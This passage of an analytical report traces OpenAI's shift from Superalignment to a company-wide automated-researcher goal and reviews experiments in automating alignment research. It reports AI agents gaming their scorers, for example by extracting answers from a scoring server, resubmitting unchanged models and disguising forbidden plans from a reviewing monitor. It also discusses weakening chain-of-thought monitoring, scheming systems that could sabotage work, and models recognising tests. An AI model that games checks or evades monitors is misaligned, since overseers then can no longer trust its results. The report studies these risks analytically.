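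The difference between five days and five months comes mostly from how visible each problem was. Anyone could recognise absurd praise in a single answer and post a screenshot of it. A delusion that grows over weeks of pleasant conversation is much harder to spot, partly because the person affected may be the least likely to complain. OpenAI also couldn't undo that harm by restoring an old model.

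A misaligned research assistant would be harder to detect and to reverse, because only the company's own staff would see its work, and restoring an earlier version would not remove its contributions to the next model. Iterative deployment therefore works well for failures that people can see and a company can reverse, but OpenAI would need other methods for the failures that Superalignment had worked on.

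### The October 2025 targets

On 28 October 2025 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced two target dates for automating research on a livestream. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that by September 2026 OpenAI planned to have a system with the abilities of a research intern that would significantly speed up human researchers. By March 2028 it wanted an AI researcher that could run research projects fully autonomously. Altman acknowledged that the company might totally fail to achieve this. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target.

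When asked when AGI would arrive, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and offered the second target, set for March 2028, in place of a definition, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending, so the automated researcher would have far more compute than Superalignment did.

But the 2028 target was for AI research in general. The Information described it as AI that can conduct research to improve itself. Superalignment's goal in 2023 had been an automated alignment researcher. An automated researcher that only made models more capable would meet the 2028 target but not Superalignment's goal.

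In the announcement, Pachocki also presented five layers of safety, from a model's values to the security of the whole system. He emphasised chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reaches its answers. He proposed leaving parts of that reasoning unsupervised during training so that it would reflect the process more accurately. This is in some tension with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to write reasoning that refers to the safety rules, because a model could learn to mention the rules whether or not they influence its answer.

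A general researcher could also work on alignment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes this argument, but the targets did not reserve any of the system's time for alignment work. If the system mainly speeds up capabilities research, $D$ in the formula above gets shorter, and what OpenAI learns from each release goes out of date sooner.

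## 2026: the automated researcher becomes a company-wide goal

On 8 June 2026, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) made building an automated AI researcher the first of OpenAI's three main goals. The other two were to speed up the economy and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They also returned to the idea behind Superalignment. They called alignment a hard research problem and wrote that OpenAI could not make enough progress on it without AI systems that "iterate alongside us", for example by testing ideas and finding mistakes.

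They expected AI systems that do AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. But they did not want to automate everything, which they thought would be dangerous and unfulfilling. They left it to people to decide what is worth doing. They also wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow down AI development when safety and alignment needed time to catch up.

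Public release played a smaller part in this plan than in OpenAI's March 2025 statement. According to Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's second phase was about learning from how people used its products. In the third phase, which was just beginning, they wanted to make advanced AI abundant and affordable. Release thus became mainly a way to spread AI's benefits and the power that comes with it.

### How the goal differs from Superalignment's

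| | Superalignment, July 2023 | OpenAI's goal, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the work | One team of 20 to 25 people | The company's whole research organisation |
| What the automated researcher is for | Alignment | AI research in general, including alignment |
| Deadline | Solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence by July 2027 | Have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Compute reserved for alignment | 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | No share promised |

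Under Leike's schedule, the automated alignment researcher would have been mostly finished by mid-2026. OpenAI's new date for an automated researcher is almost two years later, and the plan contains no date for solving alignment.

OpenAI has also described the target more and more cautiously. In October 2025, it wanted a system that could run research projects fully autonomously by March 2028. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki thought AI might by then do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its human researchers, and in September the company described an automated researcher that works under human supervision. The later versions sound safer because people stay involved, but they are also vaguer, since "a significant fraction" could mean a fifth of the research or nine tenths of it.

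OpenAI's order of priorities has changed more than the date. Leike's team waited for others to make models smarter, but in 2026 greater capability is part of the goal. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier.

Alignment became more prominent over the summer. In June it appeared in the explanation of the first goal. By 21 September, in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the goal itself included "iterating with it on the alignment problem" and finding ways to keep people involved in the self-improvement process.

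Making the automated researcher a company-wide goal solves one of Superalignment's problems. That team lost most of its influence when it lost Sutskever, but the people who now want automated alignment research run the company and its research. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but gave this a lower priority because RSI and automated alignment research were more urgent. A team of 25 could not have made that choice for the company. The disadvantage is that OpenAI has not named a group whose success depends on alignment. OpenAI had already written in May 2024 that such work "has always happened across OpenAI", and spreading the work this way makes it hard to say who is responsible if too little of it happens.

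OpenAI has not renewed its promise of compute. Neither the June plan nor Pachocki's essay mentions the 20% or offers a new figure. Brockman came closest in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Discussing GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September, he said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but did not say what share.

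### What OpenAI counted in September

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had met the first of the two targets it set in October 2025, an automated "research intern". It used the term for a system that people direct and that can carry out well-defined research tasks, some of them long enough to keep an experienced person busy for several days. OpenAI chose the target, wrote the definition and judged the result itself, and it did not say how reliably the system had to complete such tasks.

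The data published with the announcement mostly describe how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

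For every workday of human labour, the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported this as more than three days of research output, but the figure measures how long the agents ran, in units of eight hours, rather than how much research they produced. A single agent that runs around the clock provides three agent-workdays a day, whether it makes a discovery or repeats a failed test. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time, so use of agents has grown very quickly.

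Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI noted that use of its agents had also grown, but that it had much more compute than in 2025, which would let people run more experiments anyway.

From January to July, the agents' success rate generally rose for tasks of several lengths, measured by how long OpenAI estimated a person would need. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, people had to step in at least once.

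OpenAI categorized the agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scheme divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of everything, especially giving technical help and monitoring training runs. One team had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems.

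High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, which OpenAI measured in tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces. This measure may understate the agents' role in planning, because a decision like "drop this project" takes three words and a program takes perhaps 10,000. But OpenAI also wrote that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so the low figure is probably not just an effect of the measure.

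OpenAI expected research as a whole to speed up by less than these figures. It said that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time, as Amdahl's law predicts, and that compute may become a tighter limit.

### Whether the figures apply to alignment research

OpenAI published no separate figures for alignment. Its data are good evidence about the engineering that alignment shares with the rest of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and looking after training runs. Leike expected AI to take over this engineering work first, and that seems to be happening at OpenAI.

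The data are much weaker evidence about questions specific to alignment, partly because of how OpenAI measured success. An AI classifier judged whether an agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This method is reasonable for tasks such as repairing a program. But even the people who design an experiment are often unsure whether it has revealed a model's real goals, so this kind of work would tend to be left out.

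An agent also saves less time when its work is hard to check. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours. The researcher spends half an hour instructing and correcting an agent, then half an hour checking the result. The agent succeeds 60% of the time, and when it fails the researcher has to do the task by hand. The average time per task is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (1 + 6) = 3.4 \text{ hours}$$

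so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast as before. If checking takes three hours instead of half an hour, the average rises to 5.9 hours and the agent saves almost nothing. The success rate is 60% in both cases, so OpenAI's figures can't tell us whether agents speed up the parts of alignment research that are hard to check.

Experiments on alignment problems themselves are better evidence. For instance, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that AI agents could outperform experienced researchers at reducing failures that public benchmarks measure.

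OpenAI hoped automated research could help solve alignment, but it did not present its own data as proof that this works. It wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" and could not assume that alignment would keep pace with capabilities.

### Why Pachocki calls generalization the core problem

Pachocki (2026) explained much of this uncertainty in *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI published the same day. He wrote that internal results made him strongly expect the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, and that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences.

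Pachocki distinguished goal alignment, where an AI system tries to accomplish the goal people give it, from value alignment, where it acts on good general principles even when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. For example, an AI research assistant asked to raise a model's score on a safety test shows goal alignment by working hard to raise it. Reporting a fault in the test instead of exploiting it would be a sign of value alignment. Pachocki admitted that the boundary is blurry, since anyone who really cares about a goal has to work out what the person wanted. He considered value alignment more important in the long term.

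Value alignment depends on generalization because developers cannot train a model on every situation it will face. As models become more capable, people use them for more abstract problems, in settings that are less like their training and often involve other AI systems. Models also have to keep their values when they believe nobody is supervising them, which is hard to test because testing is itself a form of supervision.

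Pachocki thought that both of the main training methods were weak here. The first scores a model's behaviour against written principles during reinforcement learning, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment. This can work very well on average, but it fails when a situation differs too much from those in training and the model draws the wrong lesson from its training. The second builds on what a model learned in pretraining, for example by adding texts that encourage aligned behaviour. Later training can undo this. If developers reward a well-meaning model often enough for achieving very hard objectives, it can learn to bend its good intentions to fit whatever achieves those objectives.

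In 2023, the Superalignment team studied generalization by having small models supervise large ones. Three years later, Pachocki wrote that there was still no satisfactory theory of generalization, and he thought researchers were unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until then, he wrote, the ability to test whether an alignment method has worked is arguably even more important than the method itself.

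### Why chain-of-thought monitoring is weakening

OpenAI's main bet for such tests has been chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. During training, OpenAI rewards results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good and partly to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

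Monitoring a model's written reasoning can miss a bad tendency that the model acts on without reasoning about it first. But much of the ability of recent models comes from written reasoning, which monitoring does cover.

Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which is becoming harder to do without also influencing the reasoning. Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Improved pretraining has also made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

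Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour that a model reveals in its reasoning and 20% of the rest. If the model reveals 95% of its misbehaviour, the monitor misses 13.5% of all cases. If the model reveals only 60%, the monitor misses 38%, nearly three times as many. The monitor still catches 90% of the misbehaviour revealed in the reasoning, so a company that tests it only on incriminating reasoning would not notice the difference.

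Pachocki did not consider the problem hopeless. He wanted to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that directly access a model's internal activity, and OpenAI was already working on this. Still, he expected limited confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more. Brockman was more optimistic, telling Stratechery that OpenAI could see how to achieve good monitoring. But he agreed that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

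### Automating research and slowing down

Pachocki wanted developers to respond both by directing automated research towards alignment and monitoring and by coordinating to slow down.

He argued for automated research partly because alignment methods have tended to come out of general AI progress. RLHF, for instance, was essential to the first AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. If AI systems do most future research, people will have to make them look for the next alignment methods. He also wanted developers to build up safety cases for more capable models. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries.

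He wanted slowdowns because alignment might fall behind anyway. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He called for mandatory safety standards for continued development, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Until those existed, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and wrote that OpenAI would on its own hold back further scaling "as needed".

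Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, explained that the company has to pursue RSI to stay at the frontier, but that greatly accelerating research might not be the right choice for the field as a whole. These positions are consistent, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. But if every developer reasons this way, they will all keep going while calling for a slowdown. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised that concrete policy proposals for "pacing the frontier" would come soon, combining agreements among developers with government measures. The essay does not specify what would make a slowdown necessary, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether OpenAI should already have stopped.

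Pachocki wrote that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to protect against other AI, for example by securing important computer systems before attackers have equally good models. Kahn quoted this passage and accused Pachocki of a circular argument, in which the answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. But the passage is about defence against other people's systems, so the argument isn't circular if those people will build dangerous AI whatever OpenAI does. The argument gets weaker if OpenAI's progress makes them hurry, and Pachocki himself warned against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

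His argument about alignment has a more serious circularity. He thought researchers would probably need more powerful AI to develop a theory of generalization, but without such a theory it is hard to know whether the more powerful AI is trustworthy. Leike's answer in 2023 was to take small steps, with each trusted model helping to align a slightly more capable one. This can work as long as people can check every new model, but by Pachocki's account their main tool for doing so is getting worse. A slowdown would give them time to improve it before the next step, so the two halves of his proposal fit together better than Kahn suggested, provided the slowdown happens.

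### Paul Christiano's warning

Three days after the essay appeared, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, leading alignment research and contributing to RLHF, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The foundation also appointed him to its Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

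Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, adding that these numbers were subjective and meant to show roughly how big he thought the problem was. A steady 4% a year would total about 11.5% over three years, so he seems to expect the annual risk to grow.

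Christiano worried most about the automated researcher. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms also improve the AI researchers that develop the next ones. He thought this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limited compute. In that case, the field could make more algorithmic progress in six months than it has since the Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are built. He was very unsure when full automation would arrive and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

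He also worried that by training agents to maximize reward, developers could lead them to seek power and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

Christiano praised Pachocki's essay, and both wanted developers to be ready to slow down. But Pachocki wanted AI systems to help solve alignment, while Christiano emphasised that an intelligence explosion would make the technical problem even harder. The remedies in Christiano's statement include better safeguards, openness about evidence, shared standards and international coordination, but not automated alignment research.

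Some people in the field criticised Christiano's decision to join the board. In the LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one commenter wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers to behave with less integrity in the past. Another thought his role was defensible and trusted him to leave and explain why if that changed. Christiano asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

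### A two-week pause and where the compute went

OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause followed security incidents involving its agents, one of which affected the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and extend its monitoring. It did not halt all research, and some work resumed under stricter controls. Most of the compute that Astra used between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test the new protections.

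OpenAI added another restriction on 7 August, requiring researchers to run Astra in more secure environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at this level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as many chips as Astra. If Astra's allocation before the restriction is 100 units, the rest follows:

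| Chips used for the reinforcement learning OpenAI analysed | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

The total fell by only about 2%. This may be safe, since the restriction was meant to contain one model, and some of the replacement work may have been safety research. But it is a problem for Pachocki's proposal, because if a slowdown applies only to the most capable model, a company can use the same chips to improve its training methods on weaker models and apply those methods later. OpenAI recognised this and wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how best to use compute that comes under new controls.

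One answer would be a standing rule that gives compute freed by safety restrictions to alignment research first. Leike had expected developers to move compute to alignment whenever their methods fell short, and this is especially easy when restrictions have just freed the chips. OpenAI did not report how much of the freed compute went to alignment.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level and so needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI began releasing the model to the public that same week, about six weeks after pausing its training.

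### From public release to internal deployment

OpenAI had also paused internal use of a different model, which it had trained to work alone for very long periods and which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited use by its own staff had revealed failures its tests had missed. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.

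OpenAI added a monitor that follows a task from beginning to end and can pause it. Its earlier safeguards mostly judged one action at a time, but a series of actions can lead to a result nobody would approve even if each one looks acceptable. The company then replayed a small number of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But it had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the replays are weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

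After these tests, OpenAI restored limited access and described the episode as a success for "iterative deployment", a term it had used in 2022 for releasing models to the public. The reasoning is much the same when the users are its own staff. A few people try the model, the company fixes what goes wrong, and then more people get access.

A company that deploys a model internally can monitor its staff's use far more closely than that of hundreds of millions of customers, and can withdraw the model without disrupting anyone else's business. However, its employees are a small group who use AI for similar work, so they would probably not have discovered the delusions that some ChatGPT users developed over weeks of conversation in 2025.

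Internal deployment also doesn't give society time to adapt, which was Altman's original argument for gradual release. And it makes the public depend on the company for information, because outsiders may hear about a model's failure inside OpenAI only if the company tells them or the failure affects someone outside it.

A model can evidently do serious damage during training and testing, before staff use it for ordinary work and long before customers could report a problem. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, because of the security incidents.

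This weakens OpenAI's 2025 claim that deployment aids safety. Customers can find faults in the current model, which will help with the next one if it has the same faults. But they cannot warn OpenAI about a fault that first appears in the next model while that model is still in training. OpenAI had seen with its long-running model that tests designed for shorter tasks could miss failures in longer ones, so new ways of using models can bring new faults.

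OpenAI has since moved many of its checks to earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that makes a rigorous argument difficult. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

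The company also wants to learn some of the lessons of public release before releasing a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes monitoring during training and internal use, as well as simulations of deployment. A simulation can cover far more situations than a company's staff would create, but its results will be misleading if the model recognises it as a test, which models increasingly do.

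The outside organisations that began work at OpenAI in November may replace some of the scrutiny that the public used to provide. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and on when these organisations can publish their findings. They can examine a model before its release, but this doesn't in itself give them the power to stop its training.

That power is less clearly defined than the power to stop a release. One person who replied to Christiano on LessWrong quoted an agreement with California's attorney general, under which the Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The quoted passage does not mention halting a training run, though another person who replied thought most of the danger came from training and internal use. In its account of the summer pause, OpenAI does not say whether the committee had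 any part in the decision.

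## Experiments that test whether AI can do alignment research

The most direct tests of OpenAI's 2022 premise have come from its rival Anthropic. In two 2026 studies, Anthropic researchers gave teams of AI agents an alignment problem, a score to improve and a few days to work. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, formerly of OpenAI, worked on both studies, and Jan Leike worked on the first.

### Agents and the weak-to-strong problem

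*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents Superalignment's 2023 problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Each agent could propose ideas, write code and train models in its own isolated computing environment. The agents shared their findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score.

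The score was Superalignment's performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the strong model does as well as it would with perfect supervision. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the kind of task where Superalignment's methods had worked worst. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

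The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in about 112. The people also tuned methods from earlier papers instead of looking for new ones. The agents could check their scores on the final test an unlimited number of times, so some of their gain probably came from fitting that test.

The agents' methods were also tested on other tasks and models, and those results are more informative. The best method also worked on maths and coding tasks, while another worked on maths but failed on code. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's preferences, but they also concluded that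 the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them. This matters a lot for Leike's plan, because the purpose of the research there is to help with a different, more capable model.

The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. On the maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak supervisor. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and checking which version scored higher. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

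None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten for hundreds of hours of work. The researchers used the preference task for their main experiment because it was harder to cheat on.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues tried a similar approach on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training). For each, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a way to train the problem out of a small open-weight model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

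The agents worked in a loop:

1. Four agents read the literature and write a shared survey of existing methods.
2. Five other agents start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far, ranks a few possible methods and chooses one.
3. The agent writes a short paper about its method before it sees any results, so that it can't invent a justification afterwards.
4. One AI monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies a stronger model's answers. Another checks that the paper matches the code.
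5. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores it.
6. The agent posts the result for the others, then begins again in a fresh session with notes on what it has tried.

A run lasted up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

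They combined three to five benchmarks per failure by taking the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ values together and takes the $n$th root. Suppose one method closes 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third, while another closes 30% on all three. An ordinary average would give the first method 53% and the second 30%. The geometric mean gives the first zero and the second 30%, so an agent can't succeed by fixing only the easy cases. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

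For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also held in almost all the automated audits, in which one AI model spends several turns trying to provoke another into misbehaving. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

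This is good evidence that agents can do a common kind of alignment work. They mostly selected and refined known techniques. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that goes back to a 2023 paper. When the researchers made two agents look for more novel methods, the winning method did much better in the audits for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

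### The comparison with experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the research team implemented them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

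The human researchers, however, could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and saw each result. For three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities. The researchers would probably have found some of these problems with a quick trial run.

Trying many methods also makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good, but random variation typically moved each score up or down by 2 points. The highest score would then be about 5 points too high. The team acknowledged both problems and did not treat the result as a direct contest.

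A second experiment measured the human researchers' contribution more fairly. The team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents may not have needed guidance from experts.

In the April study, by contrast, human direction had helped. Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction. These agents made faster progress and reached a higher score than nine agents without directions, which soon converged on a few ideas. The results may differ because the August researchers supplied specific ideas, while the April directions mainly kept the agents from all doing the same thing. The April agents did much worse when they were given specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

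Both studies also relied on people to choose the problems and decide how to measure success. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) looked at this part of research by studying how agents create benchmarks, and found that humans still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas.

Chen and colleagues first published their paper as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then removed "reliably" from the title and specified that the failures were "well-characterized". The new title is more accurate, because an agent can only make hundreds of attempts to fix a failure if somebody has already found the failure and built a test for it.

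### Training a more capable model

One smaller experiment resembles the central step of Leike's plan, in which a trusted model helps align its successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% in an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

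That is a striking result for so little data, but Sonnet was trying to raise its score on this same audit, which covered only those ten failures. The early version had already received some training on alignment data. The two models were also very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger gaps.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the team did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is important because Pachocki has warned that later training can undo a model's good intentions.

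The team also checked for cheating, using a monitor that read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. It found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it had built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some of the 39 involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one reached the top three for its failure, and none was the method the team reported.

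The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because that figure counts only the cheating the team found. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious case, and most of the agents ran on the same model, so it may have shared their blind spots. *Aligning Autoresearch* introduced a test of whether agents can locate this kind of cheating, and current agents did not do well enough on it. Chen and colleagues also noted that their agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, whereas a more determined system might.

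### OpenAI's work on checking code

OpenAI's alignment researchers do not appear to have published a comparable experiment. The company's research blog would suit one, since OpenAI set it up for work that is too early or too narrow for a full paper, as *Hello World* explains.

The closest work is about checking AI-written code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warned in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly review. OpenAI therefore trained a model to review code. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the model reviewed every code change staff proposed at OpenAI, and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The model did significantly better when it could read the whole codebase rather than just the change.

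This is scalable oversight in daily use, which is more than OpenAI had in 2023. But a positive reaction only means a developer found a comment useful, and it can't reveal bugs that both the developer and the model missed. The reviewer and the system that writes the code are also part of the same model, so they are likely to miss some of the same things.

### Research without a score

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already explained why some alignment research would be much easier to automate than the rest. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorted research by how people can tell whether it is good:

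| Type of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Number go up" | They see whether a score improved | Reducing sycophancy on a benchmark |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out how a model produces a false explanation |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding which dangers a safety plan has to cover |

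Both Anthropic experiments belong in the first row. Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about the second row too, because people have a good record of judging science when they can run experiments. He was most worried about the third row. In fields such as philosophy, people have argued for centuries without settling many of the main questions, so they may be unable to tell whether an AI system has answered a similar question well.

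His answer was to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and test whether those people notice them with help from AI. OpenAI did much the same with planted bugs when it trained CriticGPT. Researchers could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.

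Carlsmith thought automation could also fail for reasons unrelated to judging research. A scheming AI system, meaning one that covertly pursues its own goal, could sabotage the work or withhold its best ideas. Withheld ideas are especially hard to notice, since there may be nothing wrong with the work the system does hand over. Or a developer might have a capable and trustworthy system but not give it enough time, staff or compute. He called such practical failures extremely serious and admitted that he had no clever response to them. Superalignment's struggle for chips shows that a developer can under-resource alignment research even before it has an automated researcher.

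### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail badly even if the agents never scheme. Like Leike, they imagined a series of models, each of which helps people study the next. At every step, the people and agents have to combine all their evidence to estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming. If the estimate is too low, they will use a dangerous model to help study the one after it.

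Making this estimate is what Bowkis and colleagues called a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A fuzzy task has no clear rule for what counts as a good answer. Many are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. A task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically wrong, so that more human feedback only teaches the model the same mistakes.

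One such task is to work out how much separate pieces of evidence add up to. Suppose $n$ studies each have a chance $m$ of missing the fact that a model is scheming. Suppose also that there is a chance $q$ that they all rest on the same false assumption, in which case they all miss it. The chance that every study misses it is

$$q + (1-q)\,m^n$$

If ten studies each miss scheming 30% of the time and share no assumptions, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all of them would miss scheming if it were, the chance is about 5%. A thousand more studies of the same kind would not reduce that, so the great advantage of automated research, its volume, doesn't help here. A company that treated the studies as independent would be far too confident.

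Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues gave several reasons to expect the problem to be worse with AI. Copies of one model have the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes, including some that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Training on human approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. The 2024 experiment in which student programmers accepted more wrong programs from a model after it was trained with RLHF is direct evidence of this.

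Science usually recovers from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Experiments eventually led them to abandon the idea, and the mistake harmed nobody in the meantime. With superintelligence, researchers might discover their error only when a misaligned system causes a disaster.

The argument shows that this could happen, but not how likely it is. Bowkis and colleagues did not estimate how often reviewers would miss a serious error, and nobody else seems to have measured this for alignment research.

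### Leike's case for optimism

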